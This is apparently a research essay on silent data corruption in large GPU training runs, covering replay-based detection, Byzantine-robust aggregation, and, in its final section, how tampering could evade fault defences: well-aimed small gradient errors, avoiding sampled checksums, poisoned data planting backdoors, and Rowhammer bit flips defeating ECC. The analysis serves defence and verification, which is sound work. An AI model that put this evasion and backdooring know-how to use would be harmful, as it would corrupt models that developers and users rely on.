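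Aegis repeats calculations on the same GPU, so it could miss a fault that produces the same wrong answer every time. All the incidents at ByteDance were intermittent, but this may partly be because Aegis can confirm intermittent errors more easily.

For errors that never reach the confirmation stage, Aegis also compares checksum differences across replicas. It issues a warning if one replica's difference is, for example, a million times the 90th percentile across replicas. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Three others were probably false alarms, because they came from different GPUs while a model was still warming up, when unusual values are common.

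### Why replay needs deterministic training

Aegis can compare two results bit for bit only because healthy hardware produces the same bits both times. Replaying entire training steps across many GPUs requires the same guarantee, which is harder to provide because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, on a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101 when added to 100.

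Besides the timing of GPU threads, the order depends on which version of a kernel the software libraries choose and which all-reduce algorithm the communication library uses. The communication library can switch from a ring to a tree-shaped all-reduce when a network card fails or bandwidth changes. Zheng and colleagues ran the same job on several network layouts and got different losses.

Changing the number of GPUs also changes the result. With more replicas, the software divides the examples differently and adds the gradients in different groups. It may also choose different kernels or split the model differently. In one ByteDance experiment, the loss differed more between healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs than between 64-GPU runs with and without a faulty GPU. Engineers who compare a small replay with the original large run could easily mistake such a difference for a hardware fault.

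ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, kernel choice, order of additions and communication pattern, including during ordinary training, so that a replay repeats the calculations that caused the problem. The time per step changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time.

### Finding the faulty GPU by replay

ByteRobust uses replay when simpler measures fail. To find one faulty machine among 24, numbered 0 to 23, it first replays the job on six groups of four consecutive machines. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and replays the job again. If machine 13 is faulty, the problem appears first in the group with machines 12 to 15 and then in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, and only machine 13 is in both.

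The groups use fewer model layers and fewer replicas than the original job but keep the same tensor and pipeline parallelism, so each machine does similar work. The method succeeds only if the fault appears in both rounds, so if the fault appears in half of all replays, the method succeeds about a quarter of the time.

SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues developed, starts after an anomaly such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It compares intermediate results instead of waiting for the anomaly to recur. In its first phase, it splits the replicas into two halves, gives both the same data, and hashes the values that GPUs pass between pipeline stages. Both halves have the same size and settings, so healthy hardware should produce identical hashes.

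A mismatch between two halves does not show which one is wrong, so SDCHunter can run a third copy on spare machines and compare all three. Once it identifies the suspicious group, engineers remove those machines and resume training from the last verified checkpoint within an hour.

In the second phase, SDCHunter replays the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one. This time it hashes the result of every operation, and the first mismatch identifies the faulty GPU. This takes less than an hour and does not hold up training. Checking the whole cluster in this much detail would be far too slow. In ByteDance's tests, hashing only the data that GPUs exchanged added 4.3% to the running time, while hashing the output of every kernel added 684%.

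The complete system slowed replayed training by less than 4% on 128 and 512 GPUs. It detected 91% of injected faults, after three steps on average. In production, however, SDCHunter starts only after a problem has been noticed, and just 16% of the injected faults were visible in the loss. The 91% must therefore be the detection rate once the comparison is running, not the share of all faults that ByteDance would catch.

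The first phase replays fewer than 100 steps. A fault that affects 1% of steps has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 steps, and one that affects 0.1% of steps has about a 10% chance. Engineers can look for rarer faults offline by repeating the triggering calculation many more times, but they first need to know which machines to test.

During the training of Gemini 2.5, Google found chips with intermittent errors within a few minutes by immediately repeating suspicious steps and comparing checksums from each chip. In earlier large runs, according to Google, engineers needed many hours to find a faulty machine and then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

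One program controls all the chips in Google's system, which made the method fairly simple to build. Because replay is quick, a false alarm causes little delay, so Google can use a more sensitive alarm than a company that has to stop the whole run. Most of the replayed steps turned out to be fine. As with Aegis, comparing a chip's two results could miss an error that the chip repeats exactly.

Comparing results from different machines would solve that problem. Ma and colleagues propose adding a shadow replica that repeats the work of a different regular replica at each step and compares the gradients. Meta describes a similar approach, in which spare machines repeat randomly selected steps.

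In a run with 1,024 replicas, one shadow replica would add only 0.1% more computation, but it would check each regular replica just once every 1,024 steps. If a replica made an error in 1% of steps, the shadow replica would take about 102,000 steps on average to catch an error. At 20 seconds per step, that is 24 days.

### Faults that no detector has found

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found 100% of the confirmed faulty GPUs in production. It had identified 40 such GPUs by then, and the other methods' scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which is one GPU out of 40. The confirmed GPUs were therefore probably the ones SDCHunter itself had found, in which case it could only have scored 100%. The comparison still shows how many of those GPUs the other methods would have missed.

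The evidence for Aegis is somewhat stronger because ByteDance also looked for faults by investigating crashes and repeating training tasks. These checks found only one faulty GPU besides the 13 that Aegis had confirmed, so Aegis caught 13 of the 14 known cases. If the GPU that repeatedly triggered warnings but passed every offline test is also faulty, Aegis caught 13 of 15. Both figures are upper limits on recall, because any undiscovered faulty GPU would lower it.

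Replaying training steps can rule out only fairly frequent faults. If a GPU completes 1,000 replayed steps without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that it errs in fewer than about 0.3% of steps. At 20 seconds per step, a GPU just below that limit would still produce an error about every two hours.

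## How far chance faults fit the Byzantine model

Since some defective GPUs will escape every detector, an operator might instead use Byzantine-robust learning, which combines the gradients in a way that limits the damage any one replica can do. Most of these methods defend against an adversary whose abilities a broken chip only partly shares.

### The model and its motives

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes training as an exchange between one server and *n* workers, which correspond to replicas. In each round, the server sends out the current weights, and each correct worker returns a gradient calculated from its own random examples. Up to *f* workers are Byzantine and may return any numbers. They know the other workers' gradients and the rule the server uses to combine them, and they can cooperate. If a worker sends nothing, the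 server counts its gradient as zero.

The paper's introduction mentions "crashes and computation errors" as a risk of spreading work over many machines, which comes close to silent data corruption. But the practical causes it gives for Byzantine failures are stalled processes and biased data samples. The abstract of the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays, biased data and attackers, and neither passage names defective hardware.

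Some papers include hardware faults among the causes of Byzantine behavior. *Aspis* (2021) cites memory chips whose bits flip when a program keeps accessing the same address, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) lists hardware malfunctions alongside attacks and poisoned data.

### Why averaging fails

The proof that averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker takes two lines. Let $V_1, \dots, V_{n-1}$ be the correct gradients and $U$ any result the last worker wants. It sends

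$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i = U.$$

In the earlier example, 1,023 replicas report 0.01 for one gradient entry. The last replica can turn the average into −0.01 by sending 1,024 × (−0.01) − 1,023 × 0.01 = −20.47. It can control a plain sum in the same way, or any weighted average that gives it nonzero weight.

A malicious worker needs the sum of the other gradients to steer the average. A GPU with a flipped exponent bit can ruin the average by sending an enormous number, but it can't steer the average because it doesn't have that sum. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by giving the bad worker zero weight, if it could identify that worker.

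### Krum and the median

Their alternative, a rule called Krum, selects the gradient with the closest neighbors. Each worker gets a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where the sum covers only the $n - f - 2$ gradients nearest to $V_i$. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score. The guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so slightly fewer than half the workers may be Byzantine. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises the limit to anything below half, the best possible, by changing one step.

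Suppose five workers report 0.009, 0.010, 0.011, 0.013 and 0.16 for a gradient with a single entry, and *f* is 1. Krum then scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbors. The value 0.010 has the lowest score, 0.000002, and 0.16 has a score of about 0.044. Krum returns 0.010, while the average is 0.041.

Krum ignores distant gradients to guard against colluding workers. A simpler rule would choose the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is always the one nearest the average. If a sixth worker is added and two of the six collude, one can send 1 and the other 0.2086, the average of all six values. The simpler rule then picks 0.2086, which is about 20 times too large. A single bad worker can't do this, and two defective GPUs could do it only by an extraordinary coincidence. Part of Krum's design therefore addresses a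 problem that chance faults hardly ever cause.

With 1,024 workers, Krum has to compare 523,776 pairs of gradients, and its basic version then uses only one gradient, which loses the benefit of averaging out noise. The proof that Krum tolerates Byzantine workers also requires the correct gradients to be close to the true gradient. If one of the 1,024 workers is Byzantine, their typical distance from it must be less than about 2.2% of the true gradient's length. Each worker sees only about a thousandth of the batch, so real gradients probably vary much more than that, in which case Krum may still work but the proof doesn't apply.

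Other rules treat each gradient entry separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that, under its statistical assumptions, the trimmed mean's error grows roughly as

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{km}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of Byzantine workers, $m$ the number of workers and $k$ the number of examples per worker. The second term is ordinary sampling noise. With one bad worker among 1,024, the first term is 1/32 of the second, so (ignoring constants) tolerating one bad replica costs little accuracy. The bound for the median has an extra term of $1/k$, which remains even if every worker is healthy.

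### What a defective GPU has in common with a Byzantine worker

The Byzantine model lets a faulty worker send any value, so it covers every error a defective GPU can make. Robust aggregation rules help mainly against large errors. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) explains that Byzantine workers can hide a bias within the normal scatter of correct gradients. A defective GPU can introduce a similarly hidden bias by accident. The worst gradient error on Amazon's machines was 5.1% of the gradient's norm, and comparing replicas won't expose an error of that size if healthy ones differ by more. Averaging over 1,024 replicas would reduce the error to about 0.005%, though it could still matter if it pushed in the same direction at every step.

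The Byzantine model also allows a faulty worker to send nothing, but this fits silent data corruption less well. A GPU that silently corrupts data still responds on time, while one that stops responding normally stalls the whole all-reduce. Operators can handle such a stall without a robust aggregation rule. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues built at Meta, a replica recovering from a failure sends a zero gradient while it loads a checkpoint, and the other replicas keep training. Silence and corruption do overlap a little, since about half the wrong values in the circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues were zeros. A faulty GPU may therefore omit part of its gradient without anyone noticing.

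Defective chips do not coordinate their errors, but their defects can have a common cause. Chips of one design may share a weak circuit, and Alibaba's defect rates varied more than a hundredfold between designs. But replicas process different examples, so two chips with the same flaw would rarely produce matching errors. Defective chips also cannot deliberately tailor their errors to what other replicas have calculated. During a ring all-reduce, a chip processes partial sums of the other replicas' gradients, and those values could happen to trigger a data-dependent fault.

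It is less clear how well chance faults fit the assumption of persistence. Most robust methods assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout training, according to Dorfman and colleagues, who consider this unrealistic for intermittent malfunctions. A permanent defect can fit the assumption even if it causes errors only occasionally, because a Byzantine worker may send correct gradients most of the time. Meta traced 37 interruptions to only seven servers, so faults often do recur on the same machines. But *f* must then include every replica with a defective GPU, even if few of them err at once. Transient faults violate the assumption because they can occur in any replica.

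Many robust methods also use gradients from earlier steps. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that a rule using only the current round's gradients may fail to converge, because small hidden biases add up. The leading remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients. For a run of 100,000 steps, the recommended averaging window is on the order of the square root of that number, or about 316 steps. One huge error would therefore distort a worker's messages for hundreds of steps after its chip had returned to normal.

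Dorfman and colleagues proposed a method with a much shorter memory and tested it on image classification. It tolerates on the order of 316 changes in the set of Byzantine workers over the same 100,000 steps. At Google's confirmed rate for Gemini 2.5, a run of that length would have about 15 corrupted steps. If each were an isolated error, the set would change about 30 times, well within the limit. A single GPU that erred in a random 1% of steps would change the set about 2,000 times.

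The model's most doubtful assumption is that the server is reliable. Blanchard and colleagues make this assumption, and *AGGREGATHOR*, a later system for Byzantine-robust training, also depends on it. An all-reduce has no separate server. The GPUs that calculate the gradients also combine them, so a robust rule running on a defective GPU could return a wrong result. Blanchard and colleagues point out that several machines could do the server's work in parallel, but that takes more computing resources.

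### Different values for different receivers

Engineers who build aircraft and spacecraft use a narrower definition. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) defines a Byzantine fault as "any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers". It also reports that designers still had misconceptions about these faults, and even about whether they were real. *Validation and Verification of Safety-Critical Integrated Distributed Systems* (Driscoll, 2011), a presentation for NASA, adds that "Byzantine" does not simply mean "bizarre".

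NASA's *Test Stories* describes such a fault during the fueling of a space shuttle in May 2008. Four control computers received data from the same interface unit, which had a cracked diode. The crack weakened some of the bits in the signal, and whether a computer registered them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. One computer disagreed with the other three, and three seconds later a second disagreed with the remaining two. Those two disagreed with each other during troubleshooting, although all four computers were healthy.

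In another case, engineers irradiated chips that ran a communication network for cars and aircraft. Some chips began to send messages slightly too early. Only chips with fast clocks accepted those messages, so the network split into groups that did not communicate with each other. Chips in a minority group were supposed to shut down, but this did not help if the faulty chip was in the majority.

By this definition, most corrupted gradients are not Byzantine, because the all-reduce gives every replica the same wrong total. The split checksums at Adept are the exception, because machines there received different totals. Blanchard's model can't represent that case, because each worker in it sends one gradient to one server.

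The distinction affects the choice of defense. *Real-Time Replica Consistency over Ethernet with Reliability Bounds* (Gujarati, 2020) addresses incorrect computation with error-correcting memory and triple redundancy, and inconsistent broadcasts with Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols. Likewise, comparing hashes of the replicas' weights helps only if the replicas have received different totals.

### What SDCHunter assumes

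Zheng and colleagues assume a much milder fault model, in which "at least one replay replica remains healthy and can serve as a reference" during a diagnosis. They justify this by their experience at ByteDance, where defective GPUs are "rare and independent".

SDCHunter needs this assumption when two replays disagree and a third copy has to break the tie. Call the first two hashes A and B, and suppose A is correct. If the third copy also gives A, the vote identifies B as faulty. If the third copy is corrupted too, the vote can fail in either of two ways:

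- The third copy gives a new hash, C. No two copies agree, so there is no majority.
- The third copy makes the same error and gives B. The healthy copy loses the vote two to one, and engineers remove the wrong machines.

One copy is healthy in both cases, so the stated assumption is not enough for a three-way vote. Because the faults are rare and independent, two copies are unlikely to err in the same short replay, and even less likely to produce identical wrong bits. If the first two copies are corrupted identically, their hashes match and no vote takes place. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot resolve cases where every copy has the same corruption. They then fall back on machines known to be good and on vendor diagnostics, which often miss such faults.

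"Healthy" also has to mean that a copy makes no error during the replay, because if one GPU in a thousand is defective, each half of a 10,000-GPU run has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one.

### Counting chips or replicas

Robust rules limit the number of bad replicas, whereas the fleet surveys count bad chips. At the commonly cited rate of one defective chip in a thousand, the chance that a 64-GPU replica contains at least one is

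$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6.2\%.$$

A run with 256 such replicas would have about 16 that contain a defective GPU. The same 16,384 GPUs give very different results if the operator divides them differently:

| GPUs per replica | Replicas | Chance that a replica contains a defective GPU | Expected number of such replicas | Most that Krum tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.8% | 16.3 | 1,022 |
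| 64 | 256 | 6.2% | 15.9 | 126 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64.1% | 10.3 | 6 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 98.3% | 3.9 | 0 |

A replica with more than about 690 GPUs is more likely than not to contain a defective one. No robust rule can guarantee a good result if half the replicas may send anything. Salpekar and colleagues use replicas of thousands of GPUs at Meta, so a guarantee that counts every replica with a defective GPU as Byzantine would not apply there unless screening had removed most of the defective GPUs.

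Far fewer replicas err at any given step than contain a defective GPU. At Google's median rate of one wrong output per defective accelerator every 45 days, 16 defective GPUs would produce one about every 2.8 days, or about one every 12,000 steps if each step takes 20 seconds. If the errors were independent, two replicas would err in the same step about once in 300 million steps. Setting *f* to 1 would then be enough, and even the run with 16 large replicas could use Krum.

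The worst machines fail more often than the median, though. Some of Amazon's defective machines produced a wrong gradient at every step, and three such machines in different replicas would require an *f* of at least 3 throughout the run. Removing the machines that fail most often lets an operator safely choose a much smaller *f*.

### Robust aggregation or replay

*Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) describes the Byzantine model as valuable because it covers both random and adversarial failures. For silent corruption, its practical attraction is that a robust rule acts before the wrong gradient reaches the weights, without anyone having to notice a problem first. SDCHunter, by contrast, cannot start until there is a visible anomaly, which most faults never cause.

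Healthy hardware can repeat a calculation bit for bit, which the Byzantine learning model leaves out. Replay can therefore expose an error far smaller than the normal differences between replicas. It also identifies the faulty machines, so engineers can remove them and go back to ordinary averaging. Removing a machine gives it zero weight in the average, which Blanchard and colleagues said would require a way to detect the bad worker.

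They rejected having all workers repeat the same calculation because it would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. That objection is strong if every step needs checking, but much weaker if faults are rare and the operator replays fewer than 100 steps after an alarm. Removing some healthy machines along with the faulty ones also wastes little capacity. Wan and colleagues remove a whole pipeline group of eight machines from a 9,600-GPU job, although usually only one or two are faulty. At eight GPUs per machine, that is 0.7% of the job's GPUs.

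A robust aggregation rule, by contrast, leaves the defective GPU in service, where its error rate may rise. It doesn't correct mistakes in the optimizer update, and it is hard to combine with a ring all-reduce, which passes along running sums that can't be used to compute a median. Xia and colleagues' list of existing defenses against silent corruption in language-model training includes monitoring of training signals, selective checks, identification of faulty devices and duplicate execution, but not robust aggregation.

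There is little direct evidence to settle the matter, because neither Amazon's researchers nor Altenbernd and colleagues trained with several replicas whose gradients a robust rule could combine. The case for replay rests mostly on the faults appearing to be rare and independent. Replay is well suited to small or recurring errors, which comparing replicas cannot reveal. It comes too late to protect a step hit by a sudden enormous gradient, but an operator could exclude any replica whose own gradient contains NaN or has an extremely large norm.

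Some Byzantine-learning research has moved toward the same combination. *ByzShield* (2020) assigns each gradient calculation to more than one machine, which takes more computing but offers stronger guarantees than robust aggregation alone. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) combines repeated calculations with filtering and also detects bad workers so that the server can ignore their results.

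## What fault defences can and cannot do against tampering

Engineers designed the defences against silent corruption around how broken chips behave. A defective GPU makes errors regardless of which checks are running, and it usually makes them again. Someone tampering with a training run, however, can choose the size, location and timing of each error. It also matters whether that person controls one replica, the training software or only some of the training data.

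| Defense | What it relies on | If someone chooses the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on loss and gradient norm | Harmful errors are large | Small, well-aimed errors pass |
| Sampled checksums | Errors do not cancel, and they recur | A fixed checksum is weak, secret random choices make it stronger |
| Replay | The inputs are right and the second machine is sound | Exposes altered calculations but not altered inputs |
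| Offline screening | The defect is still there during the test | Tampering can stop during the test or be outside the chip |
| Removing devices | Errors follow the device | Fails if the attacker's access does not depend on that device |

### Alarms, screening and removal

If an error is at right angles to the correct gradient and *r* times as long, it multiplies the gradient norm by only $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. An error 5% as long as the gradient raises the norm by about 0.12%. ByteRobust's alarm, which responds to a fivefold increase, would not go off until the error was almost five times as long as the correct gradient.

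Watching the loss has a similar weakness. Altenbernd and colleagues note that even accidental corruption can look like harmless numerical noise. An attacker could also target attention queries and keys, which a defective chip hits only by chance. Xia and colleagues found that errors there are hard to see but do lasting damage.

*ATTUNE* (2026), a paper about automatically tuning training speed, tested a loss check on deliberately inserted software faults. The check caught all five faults in the forward pass but none of the nine in the code that updates the weights. It used only the loss from the first step, which a bad update could not yet affect, so a later check might have caught more.

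Offline screening finds some faulty GPUs because a defect such as a broken multiplier is still present when the GPU is tested. But malicious software can behave normally when it detects a test, and the manufacturer's diagnostics would not run altered training code at all. Screening can still help an investigation, because a GPU that passes many realistic tests is less likely to be the source of the problem.

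Removing a GPU ended the incidents at ByteDance because every fault that Aegis detected recurred on the same device. If an attacker causes errors through a stolen account or an altered software library, the errors will continue on the replacement GPU. Someone who can make hardware look faulty could also use this defence to get healthy machines removed.

### Checksums and authentication

In the earlier matrix example, the second row of the correct product was 43 and 50, which add up to 93. Replacing them with 42 and 51 leaves the total unchanged, so a checksum based on a column of ones does not detect the change. A broken circuit will rarely make two errors that cancel exactly, but someone tampering with the result can easily choose two that do.

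The check is much stronger if the software replaces the column of ones with a column of random zeros and ones, drawn only after the GPU has delivered its result. Each entry in a row of the result is multiplied by one of these digits. If an entry is wrong, at most one of the two possible values of its digit can make the errors in that row cancel, whatever the other digits are. A wrong result therefore passes one check at most half the time, and passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million times. These limits hold for exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers the check needs a tolerance, and an attacker can choose an error that stays within it.

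ByteDance applies its checksums to only a sample of calculations. This is reasonable for a defect that keeps causing errors, since the sample will eventually include one of them, but an attacker who can predict the sample can avoid it. Choosing the sample at random after the calculation prevents this, unless the attacker also controls the checking software.

An error-detecting checksum does not authenticate data, because anyone who changes a gradient in transit can calculate a new checksum to match. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same hash, but an attacker who can replace both the data and the hash still succeeds. A digital signature prevents this because creating a valid one requires a secret key.

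A signature shows who sent a gradient and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the gradient is correct. A compromised replica with a valid key can sign a false gradient, just as a GPU with a broken multiplier can sign a wrong one. A defence against tampering therefore needs to check the arithmetic as well as authenticate the sender.

### Why replay does not expose poisoned data

Of the fault defences, replay carries over best to tampering, because it exposes a changed calculation whatever the cause. But the second calculation has to run on a machine the attacker does not control, because a compromised machine can return the same false answer every time, whereas a chip with an intermittent fault will often give a different answer the second time.

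Replay also does not check the inputs. Suppose someone plants a backdoor by adding documents to the training data that teach the model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. Two healthy GPUs calculate exactly the same correct gradient for those documents, so all the hashes match. The hashes also match if both machines run the same malicious training code.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that outsiders can repeat any training step and compare the result bit for bit. They work at Gensyn, a company with a commercial interest in verifying AI training. An audit would expose secret training on other data, because the results would not match the published ones. But it would also reproduce any bias in the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues say their method tells an auditor which biases may be present but does not remove them.

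Operators who are looking for faults usually replay a step only after an alarm, which a careful attacker would avoid setting off. Choosing steps at random solves that problem but creates another. If the operator replays a share *q* of all steps and someone has altered *k* of them, the chance of checking at least one altered step is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

Google repeated about 0.25% of the steps in its Gemini 2.5 run. If it had chosen them at random, it would have had a 92% chance of checking at least one of 1,000 altered steps, but only a 22% chance with 100 and 0.25% with one. Random replay is therefore good at catching an attack that has to alter many steps. Catching a single altered step with near certainty would mean repeating almost the whole run.

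### Random and chosen errors

Training can tolerate a fair amount of random error. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of a model's intermediate values by 10%, the loss hardly moved. That does not mean training can also tolerate deliberate changes of the same size.

The reason is geometric. Think of the gradient as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each of the model's *d* weights, and add an error of length 1 in a random direction. The squares of the error's *d* components add up to 1, so the average square is 1/*d*, and the typical component along any fixed direction is

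$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

In a model with 8 billion weights, a random error typically has only about 1/89,000 of its length in the direction of any particular change an attacker might want to make. An attacker who can choose the error can put its whole length in that direction.

Repetition widens the gap. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as the square root of the number of steps *T*, while errors in the same direction simply add up. If each error has length $\varepsilon$, the typical total along the chosen direction is

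$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{d}} \ \text{ for random errors, and } \ \varepsilon T \ \text{ for aligned ones.}$$

After 100,000 steps, the random errors have typically moved the total by 0.0035$\varepsilon$ and the aligned errors by 100,000$\varepsilon$, about 28 million times as far. Random errors would need 8 billion steps to match a single chosen error of the same length.

In real training, the optimizer rescales each update, and later gradients can counteract an attacker's change where it makes the model worse at predicting its training data. A backdoor that responds to a rare phrase hardly affects those predictions, so ordinary training may do little to remove it. The attacker also has to know which direction of change produces the desired behavior, which requires access to the model or a similar one.

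Real faults also follow patterns. The defective GPU that Lei and colleagues tested 920,000 times returned only three distinct wrong answers, and one of Meta's corrupted checkpoints had 32 wrong weights in a row. An error confined to the same 32 gradient entries has a typical component of about 18% along a direction within that block, far more than 1/89,000. If the error also keeps the same sign, it grows in proportion to *T*, just as a deliberate one would. A persistent defect can therefore do much more damage than random noise of the same size, but it is still very unlikely to push the model toward a behavior that somebody wants.

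Averages from fault injection are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. In Tyagi and colleagues' experiments, the median FP16 run was almost unharmed even with a fault in every step, but the worst 5% of runs did very badly. The median is useful to an operator worried about accidents, but an attacker who can choose the fault would choose one that does as much damage as those in the worst 5%.

### Induced memory faults

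An attacker can also cause real hardware errors. In an effect called Rowhammer, repeatedly accessing some memory cells can flip bits in neighboring ones. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a discrete GPU, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, and used the flipped bits to make AI models less accurate. It found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

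In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte. They flipped bits on four workstation cards that use GDDR6 memory, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on other cards, including the A10, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. Memory type can't fully explain the difference, because the A10 also uses GDDR6, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research.

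The GPUs in large training runs usually have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. *GPUBreach* (2026) states that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. This does not show that such memory is immune. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found a related effect in all four HBM2 chips it tested outside a GPU, with 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flipped bits as in idle chips. But the test was far from an attack on a working GPU, because the chips went one to four seconds without the refresh that restores their charge, while GDDR6 memory refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds.

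An attacker also needs to be able to run programs on the GPU. This is realistic in a cloud service where customers share GPUs, but less so in a cluster that one company reserves for its own training.

The GPUThor results show how ECC, a defence against accidental errors, can fail when someone causes the errors deliberately. ECC on the tested cards is thought to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but with three it may produce a wrong value without raising an error. With ECC switched off, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. The RTX A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

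ECC depends on flips being rare, but the researchers caused enough of them for these combinations to arise by chance. The tested part of the A5000's memory had about 94,000 flips among 16.8 million 16-byte blocks. If the flips had landed at random, about 265 blocks would have had two, and there would have been about a 39% chance of at least one block with three. On the A6000 with ECC on, the researchers still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, as well as some silent corruption.

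According to OSG, NVIDIA advises keeping ECC on but not relying on it alone, isolating the GPU from the host computer's memory, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets. Lin and colleagues agree that a sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors, and fully silent errors are not recorded. The researchers also recommend stronger error correction and memory that checks the integrity of its contents.

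An induced fault can be hard to distinguish from ordinary wear. The affected cards replace a damaged row of memory with a spare after an error that ECC cannot repair. A card that runs out of spares, after nine such errors in one memory bank or 512 across the card, is flagged as defective. An operator following the usual procedure would return it to the manufacturer and might never look for an attacker.

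### Telling a fault from an attack

At Gemini 2.5's rates, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 250 replays and 15 confirmed corruptions. If an attacker caused three more, the total of 18 would not look suspicious. Even without an attack, if faults were independent and averaged 15 per run, about 3% of runs would have 23 or more. Real faults often come in bursts from the same chip, which makes the total vary even more. The count alone can therefore reveal only an attack that adds many corruptions.

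Engineers can learn more about the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the errors stay with a GPU when it moves to another server and runs another job, the GPU is probably defective. If they affect different GPUs at only one site, the cause could be the power supply, the cooling, a bad batch of chips or tampering by someone with access to the building. If they appear on any machine that runs a certain version of the software, engineers should look for a bug or malicious code. The Rowhammer results show that errors can also occur only while a particular user's program is running on the same card, a pattern that is easy to miss.

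*Plumbline* (2026), a system for validating training software, makes this kind of comparison easier by recording what a run did, then repeating failed checks at a smaller scale or with one setting changed. The records are necessary because the first visible symptom may not appear where the fault is. When one GPU fails, for example, the others may just appear to be waiting.

Defective hardware can behave in ways that look like tampering. Closer monitoring made errors rarer on defective machines at ByteDance and Amazon, probably by changing the timing or the load, so errors that disappear when engineers start monitoring don't necessarily mean that someone is trying to avoid detection.

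Errors that never recur are more informative, but only when there are several of them. None of ByteDance's 18 confirmed incidents was a one-off, but with so small a sample the true share could still be around 15%. At that share, one or two one-offs among 15 errors would be unremarkable, while six or more would occur less than 2% of the time. Google's chips may behave differently, so an operator would need a history of its own hardware to make a proper comparison.

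Evidence of intent has to come from the pattern and effects of the errors. There is no reason to expect a broken circuit to produce errors that repeatedly cancel in a checksum, occur only in steps that nobody samples, or push the model toward one particular response. Any of these would be much stronger evidence of tampering than a high error count. Engineers can repair the model before they know whether the errors were deliberate, because returning to a clean checkpoint and repeating the steps correctly removes the effect of an altered calculation in either case. They still need to find the cause to prevent it from happening again.

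### Verifying a training run

Researchers in verifiable training want to prove to an outsider that a company trained a model as it said it did. They are concerned with a dishonest trainer rather than a defective chip, but like ByteDance's engineers, they have to account for healthy machines that can give slightly different results. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that a whole training run has no single correct outcome, because a different random starting point leads to a different but equally valid model. A few steps from a known state with known data are much easier to check.

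An early method, proof of learning, lets the verifier repeat selected steps and accept small differences. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that a dishonest trainer, whose errors are chosen rather than random, can hide a false history within this tolerance. *TAO* (2025) keeps a tolerance but sets a separate limit for every operation, which should make a false history harder to hide. *Plumbline* tests its own tolerances by injecting a known fault and confirming that the check catches it, although this works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

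The alternative is to make the results match exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) do the calculations in 64-bit numbers and regularly round them to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from two types of GPU may differ in the last digits, and rounding usually removes the difference. If a number is close to the point where rounding switches from down to up, one GPU may round down and the other up, so the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image network and for GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

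Exact agreement slows training more when it has to hold across different kinds of machines. Fixing the order of calculations added less than 0.01% to ByteDance's step time, but engineers have to replay the job on the same kind of hardware with the same settings. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced all 2,100 steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, with about 9% to 13% more time. OPEN-1B's results match even between GPUs and CPUs, but its training on 48 GPUs ran about five times slower than with optimized software. Hashing the full training state added another six seconds to a step of about 22 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, which seems fair, though few companies would choose it for a large model if it slowed training as much as it did for OPEN-1B.

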